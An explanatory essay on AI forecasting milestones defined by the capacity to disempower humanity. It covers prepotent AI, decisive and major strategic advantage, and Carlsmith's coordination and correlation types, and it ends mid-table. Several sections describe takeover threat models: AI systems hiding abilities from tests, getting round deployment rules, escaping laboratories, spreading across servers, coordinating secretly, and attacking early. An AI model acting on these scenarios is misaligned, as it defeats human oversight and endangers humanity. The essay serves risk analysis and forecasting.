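# Defining AI Milestones by the Capacity to Disempower Humanity

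## Milestones defined by danger and milestones defined by ability

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability or influence. Nobody can put a date on "progress", so forecasters choose milestones. A milestone is a description of a future state that is specific enough for people to attach years and probabilities to it and, ideally, agree afterwards on whether it happened. "A computer beats the world chess champion" was a good milestone. "Machines can do every job" is also a milestone, but it is much harder to check.

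Researchers use surveys to estimate when a milestone will be reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Newspapers and policy papers quote the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent. That year depends on how respondents interpreted the milestone's description.

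Most well-known milestones compare AI with human workers, human minds, or past economic upheavals. A smaller group concerns whether people could still stop AI systems that acted against them.

### Three familiar milestones

Human-level AI is the most common target. Grace and colleagues used a version called "high-level machine intelligence", which measures both skill and cost. It arrives when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

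The term "high-level machine intelligence" has more than one definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI of roughly human breadth. One is an older survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence, which required only that a system carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than the definition above.

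Transformative AI is a milestone of effect. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It means AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a term that would cover systems lacking many human abilities, since AI that did nothing except speed up science might change the world as much as the steam engine did. Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

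- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment worldwide, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of human labour.
- It could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

The first two are again tests of ability, so even a concept defined by effects relies partly on ability when someone has to judge whether the milestone has been reached. The bar is also easy to underestimate. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Many technologies are called "transformative" in ordinary speech, but very few of them compare with the invention of farming.

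The third term is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The definition includes nothing about cost or economic effects.

A survey from spring 2026 suggests that people who think about AI milestones distinguish between what AI can do and the effect it has. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the same panel's answers to a question about each. The first asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 24 percent chance to an impact on the scale of agriculture and a further 11 percent to one comparable with the rise of humans, for a total of 35 percent for something like transformative AI. The second asked about AGI, defined as a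 commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Averages and medians are not directly comparable, but some of these experts seem to expect a change on the scale of agriculture before AI can match good professionals in all these occupations.

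### A milestone about control

None of the three definitions includes danger. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's collective ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive it. Takeover is disempowerment in which AI systems seize control, rather than humanity drifting into dependence or handing control over. These terms raise the question of when AI could take control and keep it. Disempowerment-capable AI is AI that could do so, whether or not it ever tries.

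We can test whether a program plays chess better than people by having it play against them, but a test of whether AI could disempower humanity would have to account for everything people might do in response, including shutting down data centres and calling on other AI systems for help. The result therefore depends as much on the state of the world as on the AI, and it can change even if the AI does not.

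AI could therefore reach an ability milestone either after it becomes dangerous or before. Andrew Critch and David Krueger argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that AI does not have to be human-level, general or superintelligent to threaten human survival, because a narrower set of abilities might be enough. Sarma and colleagues warn, more mildly, that dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology may come before AGI, however it is defined. Conversely, AI might do every job more cheaply than people, but only in short supervised stretches and on hardware that people can reliably switch off. Such AI would count as human-level, and very likely as transformative, but it could not seize power.

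Of the milestones defined by ability, superintelligence is the hardest to separate from danger. Bostrom argued that it would probably be unstoppable, and *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on Critch and Krueger's paper, questions whether a superintelligence that humanity could stop is a meaningful idea. If it isn't, superintelligence would be sufficient for disempowerment but still not necessary, so a forecaster who waited for it might be looking at the wrong date.

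The worry is older than any of these terms. In the BBC radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing (1951) supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere once it is running, they need to be certain beforehand that its purpose is the one they actually want.

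Wiener's conditional contains the main reason forecasters want a milestone of this kind. Suppose a company trains an AI system whose aims differ from what its makers intended. As long as people can notice what the system is doing and shut it down, the mistake may do damage, but they can correct it. People then have two protections, the system's good behaviour and their own ability to cope with bad behaviour. Past a certain level of AI capability, they lose the second, and their safety depends entirely on how the AI systems behave. If forecasters can date that change, researchers know how long they have to learn to verify an AI system's aims, and governments know how long they have to strengthen the defences that would delay it. Catastrophe might not follow the change, since AI systems that could take control might never try to.

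Writers have defined this threshold in several ways, for example as AI whose effects no group of humans could stop ("prepotent" AI), or as a position from which an actor would succeed in taking over the world if it tried (a "decisive strategic advantage"). In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that whether AI could take over the world is her professional concern, but she declines to forecast that directly because people disagree about what counts as a takeover. Her substitute is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain it, that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. This milestone is relevant to danger because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also bring about their own end. It is easier to recognise than takeover capability but may come later, since Cotra grants that AI might take over and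 stay in control while still depending on people for physical work.

### The date of a capability and the date of an event

Any milestone can have more than one date. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; people later build it into widely used products; and later still it begins to affect productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. The gaps can be much shorter for software because it spreads over existing networks, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

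The distinction matters more for takeover, because the event may never follow the capability. The capability date is when AI systems exist that would succeed in taking control if they tried, and the event date is when they do take control. Someone could, without contradiction, be nearly sure that the capability will arrive within twenty years and think a takeover is unlikely ever to happen.

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, adds a third date, which he thinks should guide people's plans. This is the point of no return, the day when those trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to give it safe aims, and rivals are about to build and release their own. The takeover might still be years away, but it is already too late to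 prevent it. In another example, AI is weak at everything except persuasion, and persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the problem seriously. In that case, the point of no return comes before any AI system is able to take over. The three dates therefore have no fixed order, except that a takeover cannot happen before an AI is capable of one.

In a sequel, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world economic growth speeds up noticeably. He says his arguments are not conclusive, but if they are even roughly right, anyone who waits for transformative AI to show up in growth statistics may notice it too late.

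### How far a definition can move a forecast

In a later 2026 post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple the median forecast. Suppose two definitions describe stages of progress four years apart. Switching from the earlier stage to the later one triples the wait for a forecaster who expects the earlier stage in two years, but adds only a tenth for one who expects it in forty.

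Her own example is the automation of AI research. She had earlier defined "full automation" as the point at which the leading AI company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress. The 25 percent, she says, is fairly arbitrary, and she now distinguishes three thresholds that a field can cross:

- **Adequacy:** with all the humans gone, machines can still make some progress, however slow. Farming has never reached this, because without people the tractors would stand idle.
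- **Parity:** losing the machines would slow the field down more than losing all the humans.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would speed the field up, as it already would in chess.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Someone with this forecast who was asked when AI will automate AI research could therefore answer "two years", "four years" or "five years", depending on which milestone they meant. She applies the same thresholds to the production of AI, meaning the whole chain of mines, chip factories and power stations. Once AI reaches supremacy there, she writes, a takeover would be "trivial" for any AI systems that attempted one. That places takeover capability no later than the last of her milestones, but the scheme doesn't specify how much earlier it might come.

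Wording can change forecast dates even when the event being forecast hardly changes. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the answers should be close. But the averaged forecasts reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The survey team does not know why. The occupations question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, which may have shifted people's expectations, and only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. An earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also suggested that some respondents may have taken the occupations question to be about actual adoption, although the wording told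 them not to.

Cotra's thresholds are different stages of progress, so a careful forecaster should give them different dates. The seventy-year gap between tasks and occupations looks more like a sign that respondents had no settled view. A published date for human-level AI should not be treated as a date for disempowerment-capable AI, because the two milestones differ and the date for the first depends heavily on the question's wording.

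Forecasters will still disagree even with better definitions. Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains among people with similar training who share both the definition and the evidence. Cotra's self-sufficient AI is about as concrete as a milestone of this kind can be. When she debated it with the journalist Timothy B. Lee (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*), they were discussing the same milestone, but she thought it nearly imminent and he thought it might never happen.

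## Prepotent AI and change that humanity cannot stop

Critch and Krueger define their milestone by what people could do about AI, rather than by what AI systems could do without people, as Cotra does. Their 2020 paper, usually known by its acronym ARCHES, mostly assesses twenty-nine technical research directions by how they bear on human survival. For that purpose, Critch and Krueger wanted a word for AI that people could no longer stop, without implying superintelligence or even a single machine with aims of its own. They chose "prepotent", an uncommon adjective meaning very powerful or predominant.

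An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, at least as much as humanity has, and in a way that humanity could not stop. Critch and Krueger use "system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same developers. A single program could be prepotent, as could ten thousand programs owned by rival firms.

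### The two clauses

The impact clause sets how large the change must be. Humanity's transformation of the Earth so far includes both farming and industry, so the threshold is a little higher than Karnofsky's for transformative AI, which requires a transition comparable to either the agricultural or the industrial revolution. Critch and Krueger treat the two thresholds as roughly the same.

The clause is about what the technology would do once deployed. An AI system that could transform the world, but whose deployment would leave it much as it was, is disempowerment-capable but not prepotent. Forecasting prepotent AI therefore involves predicting how a system would behave as well as what it could do.

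The stopping clause requires that no group of people alive at the same time as the technology could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all of them suddenly agreed that it should end. Such agreement never happens, but imagining it helps distinguish a transformation that people cannot stop from one that they have the means to stop but fail to agree on stopping. The two can look alike from outside.

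Industrial chemicals are an example of change that humanity could stop but does not. Scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned CFC production, fourteen years later. People could have stopped production at any time in between. Carbon emissions have continued for much longer because each country follows its own economic incentives. Neither case is close to prepotence, however bad the damage, because countries could stop the cause by agreeing to.

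Critch and Krueger add that altering the transformation does not count as stopping it. Suppose an AI-run industry is covering the planet with factories, and people can persuade it to build in deserts first. That influence may be valuable to them, but it doesn't let them decide whether the factories are built. Without this rule, almost any technology would count as stoppable, since people can nearly always influence a process slightly. The rule also means that an AI could be prepotent without disempowering humanity, because people with a great deal of influence over a change they cannot stop might still be said to steer their own future.

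### Four cases

A nuclear arsenal kept in its silos meets neither clause of the definition. It has shaped politics for decades without remaking the planet, and people could dismantle the warheads if everyone agreed to. But a large enough nuclear exchange might change the Earth as much as industry and farming did, and no agreement could stop missiles already in flight. Whether an arsenal meets the two clauses therefore depends on whether "deployment" means keeping the weapons or using them. An arsenal is also not an AI system unless automated decision-making controls the launch.

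The fossil-fuel economy does much better on impact, since it powered a large part of the transformation that the clause uses as its yardstick, but it fails the stopping clause. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a later classification of large-scale risks from AI, observes that the industry is very difficult to shut down or even regulate, and blames oil companies' interference with regulators. That interference makes it harder for people to agree to stop, but a unanimous humanity could stop burning coal, oil and gas, although many people would go cold and hungry. The warming already caused would persist, but the economy fails the clause as long as people could stop the process, even if they could not undo its effects.

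The definition does not say how much harm people would have to accept to stop the AI. If they came to depend on AI for food and power, they might be able to switch it off only by starving. Under the strict wording, that AI would not be prepotent because they could still stop it. Critch gives a looser version on his web page for *ARCHES*, where prepotent AI is transformative and "impossible or very difficult" to turn off by coordinated human effort. That version would probably include the starvation case. It seems closer to what matters, because the ability to switch off an AI gives little protection if no sane population would use it. But it requires a judgment about what counts as "very difficult".

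A program that copies itself from computer to computer, that no security firm can get rid of, and that only slows the machines down slightly would be the reverse of the fossil-fuel case. In practice it may be close to unstoppable, though a unanimous humanity could presumably switch off every computer at once. Either way, its effect is too small to satisfy the impact clause. Critch and Krueger similarly observe that the internet has no owner and is not easy to shut down by legitimate means.

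The last case is a benevolent system that no one can switch off and that ends disease and rebuilds the world's cities and energy supply. It meets both clauses of the definition, which apply whether or not the change is good. In a 2020 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch said one can imagine a powerful system "looking after you, but not letting you control it". The same system would not be prepotent, however powerful it was, if it shut itself down whenever humanity as a whole asked.

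### Three abilities that might suffice

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably physically possible, because humans are a product of evolution and there is no reason to suppose that their control over the physical environment is the greatest possible. They name three kinds of ability, any of which might be enough to make an AI prepotent.

Technological autonomy is the most demanding. It means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new and independent research and engineering. AI with this ability might build prepotent systems. It might also become prepotent itself, by expanding its activities in the physical world until people could no more contend with them than other animals can with human industry.

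Replication speed is the ability of AI systems to copy themselves and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. A virus can destroy a large animal in a similar way. It takes the animal's cells apart for material to make more viruses, and the animal dies as a side effect. The virus doesn't need to be more intelligent than its host, because it only has to solve the narrow problem of overwhelming or evading the immune system. The host's general intelligence does not help if its immune system fails.

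The analogy supports Critch and Krueger's point that a narrow ability can in principle defeat a more intelligent opponent. It is much weaker evidence about how easy this would be for AI. A virus finds the machinery for copying itself in every cell it enters, whereas software needs chips and electricity, and people or machines must produce more of them. Human societies can also invent new defences while an attack is under way.

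Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one person's highly influential words at a time of geopolitical unrest. But Hitler needed a party, a police force and an army to act on his words, and an AI that relied on persuasion would also need people and institutions to act for it.

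None of the three requires a system that is good at everything. In *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), its announcement of the paper, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Critch worked, described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come first. Critch calls it weaker than human-level AI as well. "Weaker" has to mean that prepotence needs fewer abilities, not that all human-level AI is prepotent, since people might still be able to switch such AI off.

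### Nested categories and the order of dates

Prepotent AI is the middle of three nested categories. All prepotent AI is transformative, and all unsurvivable AI is prepotent. Unsurvivable AI is AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species could not survive. Critch and Krueger also call this "misaligned prepotent AI", an unusually narrow use of "misaligned" that excludes a prepotent system that kept a few thousand people alive in misery.

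They chose survival as the threshold because people can agree on what it means. In the interview, Critch contrasted this with Bostrom's broader idea of existential risk, which includes permanent stagnation and futures of deep suffering. People can disagree about which of those are as bad as extinction. Extinction raises fewer questions, though one is whether humanity survives if everyone is replaced by a digital copy of their own mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints. Of the three categories in ARCHES, prepotent AI is the closest to disempowerment because it includes cases in which people survive without control.

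The nested categories leave out an important case, in which a united humanity could have stopped an AI but everyone dies because humanity never unites. Such an AI is not prepotent, so it is not unsurvivable either, and anyone watching only for prepotence would miss it. Critch and Krueger do name an intermediate category, "extinctive" AI, but it covers only prepotent systems that lead to extinction even though people could at every point have avoided it.

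Because the categories are nested, the dates on which they arrive have a fixed order:

*T*(transformative) ≤ *T*(prepotent) ≤ *T*(unsurvivable)

Each date marks a "deployment event", so a prepotent system confined to a laboratory does not trigger any of them. After the transformative date, a huge change is coming, but people may still be able to stop or reverse it. After the prepotent date, they cannot stop it, though they may be able to steer it. After the unsurvivable date, they cannot prevent their own extinction. All three dates could fall on the same day, and the later ones might never come.

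Critch and Krueger also count it as a deployment event when a system already in use moves into a new category, because from then on people have lost as much control as if someone had switched on a prepotent system. This can happen because the system gained an ability after release, or without any change in the system. In one of their scenarios, a war destroys human resources and coordination, the AI systems in use do not adjust, and they become unsurvivable because people are now easier to harm. A system could become prepotent in the same way.

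### Why unstoppable change might be unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger use what they call the human fragility argument to explain how prepotent AI, which is not deadly by definition, could make the Earth unsurvivable for people. People can live only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure and radiation. They need oxygen, liquid water and complex digestible food, and air and water free of a great many poisons. Machines can work outside these limits, including under the sea, in space and on Mars. Prepotent AI would by definition change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not stop the change when it approached one of their limits. Many kinds of change would cross a limit if they continued for long enough. Most possible future states of the Earth are therefore unsurvivable, and prepotent AI that nobody has tried to make safe is likely to bring one about.

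The argument is strong largely because human survival depends on many conditions. Each route to extinction may be improbable even when the chance that at least one occurs is high. Suppose people need twenty conditions to survive, and an unstoppable transformation has a 5 percent chance of ruining each of them. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one condition fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

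Treating the conditions as independent is a large assumption. The survival of the oxygen and of the water may both depend on whether the AI systems protect the conditions for human life at all. If that alone determined all twenty conditions, they would hold or fail together, and the probability of extinction would be 5 percent instead of 64. Careful design would lower all the risks at once. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable, but they acknowledge that the real question is which systems people are likely to build, and that this depends on how much effort goes into safety. Companies build AI to be useful to customers, who need oxygen and water to live, so the systems they build are not arbitrary.

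Another weakness of the argument is that it needs the transformation to keep growing until it crosses a limit. The impact clause requires only a change as great as the one humanity has caused so far, which people have lived through. Continued growth is plausible for an industry that has no reason to stop expanding. But a system that rebuilt the world's economy once and then levelled off would also be prepotent, and the argument gives much less reason to expect it to be fatal. Still, humanity's survival so far is only limited reassurance. People have had a reason to keep the air breathable, since they breathe it themselves, yet Critch and Krueger point out that human activity now has the potential to destroy the species as a side effect.

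The argument does not settle how much care would be enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex, tightly connected systems should be expected to fail catastrophically. Research on highly reliable organisations has found that people can run some hazardous systems for decades without an incident, but prepotent AI would have to stay safe indefinitely. The argument therefore makes a good case that carelessly built prepotent AI would be extremely dangerous, but it does not show how likely catastrophe would be if people had tried hard to make the AI safe. CHAI's announcement went further, calling the threat from prepotence "arguably inevitable".

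### Could it be desirable, or unavoidable?

Critch concluded in the interview that people should not make prepotent AI. He said that if humanity loses control of the knobs, they might end up in the wrong positions.

Critch and Krueger see even aligned prepotent AI as an unnecessary risk, since AI that people can stop could also bring enormous benefits. Someone might reply that humanity needs a guardian with good aims that nobody could switch off, because it would protect people from every later dangerous technology, and no dictator could seize it or force its operators to misuse it. Critch and Krueger allow that people might eventually be able to hand over control of the Earth and survive, if the whole research community took up the problem of preserving human life.

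The disagreement is about whether a stoppable guardian could protect humanity, since a system that its owners can turn off may be one that their enemies can turn off too. Under the stopping clause, a guardian that resisted every faction and stopped only when almost all of humanity told it to would not be prepotent. If engineers could build one, it would offer most of the protection while leaving a way to correct their mistakes. Full prepotence would be better only if nearly everyone wanted the guardian to stop and was wrong to want it, which could happen if, for instance, something had deceived them all. But planning for that case means trusting the builders' judgement over that of the whole species, with no remedy if the builders are mistaken.

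The other objection is that prepotence will come whether or not anyone wants it. One version is a conceptual argument that a permanent worldwide ban on prepotent AI would need an enforcer so powerful that it would itself be prepotent. This holds only if the ban has to be irrevocable. Inspectors and treaties that people could repeal would not be prepotent, because humanity could stop them, and they might still last a long time.

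A more serious argument that prepotent AI is unavoidable rests on competition. Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" is that soon after somebody learns how to make a powerful AI system serve one person effectively, others will want to share control of it or copy it. Restraint then has to hold across many companies and governments. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol and the informal community that governs the internet's technical standards by rough consensus as grounds for hope, and the First World War, in which tactics lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas, as grounds for pessimism, but they do not choose between the two views. "Unavoidable" is too strong, because until the prepotent date a united humanity could, by definition, stop every system in operation. People may well be likely to fail to unite in time, but if so, that is a reason to work on safety and agreement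 early, and it does not make the outcome desirable.

### Crossing the threshold without noticing

People could pass the prepotent date without anyone deciding to. Critch and Krueger divide the ways unsurvivable AI might come into use into five types, based on what its developers knew and intended. Two of these types require no recklessness or malice about prepotence.

In "unrecognised prepotence", a single team is responsible for a prepotent AI system but does not realise that it is prepotent. The system may be prepotent before release, and the team may have skipped the assessment or got it wrong. Or it may become prepotent after release, while the team knows too little about how it is interacting with the world or fails to draw the right conclusion from what it knows. The mistake is especially dangerous because the team designed its safety measures for a less powerful system, and so has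 probably misjudged what would make this one safe.

Ordinary testing may not be enough to prevent this. Rejecting systems that show alarming abilities will tend to favour systems whose abilities don't show up in tests. A system that can plan and reason about people might also learn to get round a rule against deploying prepotent AI because the rule interferes with its assigned objective. Critch and Krueger say that avoiding the problem requires a rigorous scientific theory of when a system is or might become prepotent, and that the theory must account for systems that hide their abilities.

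In "uncoordinated development", no single team is responsible for creating the prepotent AI. In Critch and Krueger's example, one group deploys a powerful system for managing machine-learning work online. The system is not prepotent because it lacks a key cognitive ability. At about the same time, another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability. The system learns of the algorithm, uses it, and becomes prepotent. Each group could have tested its own product honestly and found nothing wrong. Critch and Krueger compare the build-up of such ingredients to pollution, which also comes from many separate decisions that make sense locally.

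Their remedy is for respected assessors to examine publicly available algorithms and hardware and judge what people could build by combining them. A commenter on the LessWrong page *ai research considerations for human existential safety* wondered how realistic this is, since an assessor might need to know how to build the dangerous system to recognise its parts. The worry is fair and becomes more serious as the assessors get better, because a published list of dangerous combinations would also be a guide to making them.

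Critch's later work with Stuart Russell sorts risks in a similar way but has a lower threshold. It classifies "societal-scale" harms by who is accountable for them. Its "diffusion of responsibility" type closely resembles uncoordinated development. Its "bigger than expected" type resembles unrecognised prepotence, except that the AI need only have much more impact than its creators foresaw, as with a laboratory leak or a surprisingly addictive product. Harms that people manage to reverse also count, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms from many companies cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes, before people intervened and repaired the damage. Even in Critch and Russell's story about a self-contained economy of automated companies, the best ending is that people manage to shut it down, which causes decades of hardship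 and possibly famine. Under the strict 2020 wording, an economy that people could still shut down would not have been prepotent.

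## Decisive strategic advantage, held by one AI or by many

A state, a company or an AI system has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are great enough for "complete world domination". Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It describes only what an actor could do, whereas whether an AI system is prepotent depends on what it would do to the Earth once people deployed it.

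Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it would decide humanity's future alone. Katja Grace (2014) summarizes his chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. Grace writes that the leading project could use its advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

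Whether an actor has a decisive strategic advantage depends on the strength of its opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may also have to be safe from later attacks. Some definitions require this safety. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures to every possible move by an opponent, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the actor be able to hold its position indefinitely. An AI system that could seize every government, only to lose control a decade later, might satisfy Bostrom's wording, but it would not meet either of these definitions or have disempowered humanity in the lasting sense.

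It is hard to say how large a lead is enough. Commenters on Grace's post discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Some objected that the Spaniards also had help from disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice. If he is right, an AI's advantage depends partly on how divided people are.

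Other cases suggest that a vastly superior power can still fail. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off everyone who tried to make contact. But he is asking whether a state could impose its values without doing unacceptable moral harm. A state willing to kill the islanders could easily take North Sentinel, and an AI system indifferent to human life would not be held back by moral concerns either. Mateusz therefore allows that an AI might be able to take over civilisation even if it couldn't give any state a decisive advantage.

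Bostrom thought that a lead of months might be enough if progress accelerated sharply, since the leading project could reach superintelligence while its nearest rival was still far behind. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a guest note to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter answered that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could control the world's armies. A company spending $100 billion would also need only a hundredfold increase in productivity to reach the same output. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals using today's AI, but not over rivals whose systems are only slightly behind.

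### A weaker advantage that is enough for catastrophe

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Kaj Sotala, 2018) proposed a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage". An AI system has one if its advantages are great enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk of serious worldwide damage to human well-being, with at least ten million deaths.

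One reason for the lower bar is that an AI could cause a catastrophe without gaining dominance. For example, it might launch an attack that kills most of humanity and also destroys the computers it runs on. By Bostrom's definition, that AI never had a decisive strategic advantage.

Sotala's other main reason is that an AI may act before it is ready. Suppose two AIs could each take over given enough time to prepare. One of them has a 10 percent chance of success if it acts now. Waiting a year would raise that to 40 percent, but there is an 80 percent chance that its rival would act first and prevent the attempt. Waiting therefore gives it a 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent, chance of success, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many prototypes reason this way, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain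 them. An AI might also aim for less than takeover, such as enough independence to resist a stronger AI later.

A threshold of ten million deaths measures harm, not the loss of control that disempowerment involves. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed more people than that and left humanity running its own affairs. Sotala observes that someone with only human intelligence could start a third world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. A date for major strategic advantage therefore can't stand in for a date for disempowerment-capable AI, and would probably be earlier. But Sotala also argues that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, and that another out-of-control AI project might then do even more damage. A failed attempt to disempower humanity could therefore bring forward the date when a later one succeeds.

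### Four types of decisive advantage

Grace notes that an AI program could be enormously capable and still hold no decisive advantage. Its instances might together outperform the rest of humanity, but they don't act as a unit if they work for different owners with different aims. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter he summarized in 2018, considers scenarios with varying numbers of AI systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) distinguishes four types of decisive advantage in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, and a group of AI agents can hold three of them.

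Carlsmith defines a decisive advantage as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. Saying who has it requires a way of counting agents. He tends to treat copies of an AI as one agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same outcome in the world. Successors that an AI has trained to share its goals also count as part of that agent. Models from two different companies are separate agents even if their goals happen to match, and so are copies that each care only about their own fate.

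An agent has a **unilateral** advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. Humans then lose power if that agent tries to take over. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this, and may be able to, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to each AI system. That would be hard if an agent could copy or improve itself very quickly, or if it started far ahead of everything that might oppose it.

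A set of agents has a **coordination** advantage if they would succeed by acting together and are able to coordinate. Humans lose power if all the agents in the set take part and do coordinate. Carlsmith expects this kind of advantage to be harder to avoid than one held by a single agent, because the most likely defence against one powerful AI agent is other powerful AI agents. Stopping a superhuman hacker may take a superhuman security system, and a country facing an army run by AI will want one of its own. He thinks people will probably eventually build an agent that only other AI agents can restrain. That agent and the agents restraining it may then be strong enough together to defeat everyone else.

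The last step can fail, because the agents may have no private channel through which to plan, or because people might be able to rely instead on AI that is not an agent or on ordinary tools whose workings they can verify. But Carlsmith thinks it likely that some set of agents will eventually have a coordination advantage if development continues unabated. He suggests that preventing AI systems from coordinating could be an important defence while they are only somewhat superhuman, but he is much less hopeful about highly superintelligent ones.

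Agents have a decisive strategic advantage through **short-term correlation** if humans would lose power when all the agents sought power within a short period, each for its own purposes and without needing to coordinate. One agent might escape from its laboratory and spread across servers in one country. A few days later, another might do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If enough agents do this, people cannot respond fast enough.

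For that to happen, the attempts have to occur close together in time. This is very unlikely if "short" means the same instant, but much more likely if it means days or weeks, because a single event can prompt many agents to act. A war might make people easier to overpower, or one agent's open rebellion might encourage others to join in for a share of the spoils. Carlsmith considers this type harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, since cutting off communication between the agents does not remove it.

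With **long-term correlation**, humans would lose even if the attempts were spread over a long period. Where it exists, it is more worrying than short-term correlation, because loosely related failures are enough for humans to lose. It is also easier to prevent, because if six months pass between two escapes, people have time to deal with the first agent and recover before the second gets going. Carlsmith concedes that calling either kind of correlation a "strategic advantage" stretches the term, since the agents have no common strategy and might even be fighting one another.

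### Twenty agents that cannot win alone

Suppose twenty companies each run one AI agent. The agents are about equally capable, and none could defeat the rest of the world, so none has a unilateral advantage. People can contain up to nine rogue agents at a time, but ten would overwhelm them. Whether the other types of advantage exist depends on whether the agents can communicate without people noticing, and on how long people need to contain one agent. Let "short" mean a week and "long" a year, and assume that agents which go rogue independently do so at even intervals.

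| Time people need to contain one agent | Agents can communicate secretly | Agents cannot communicate |
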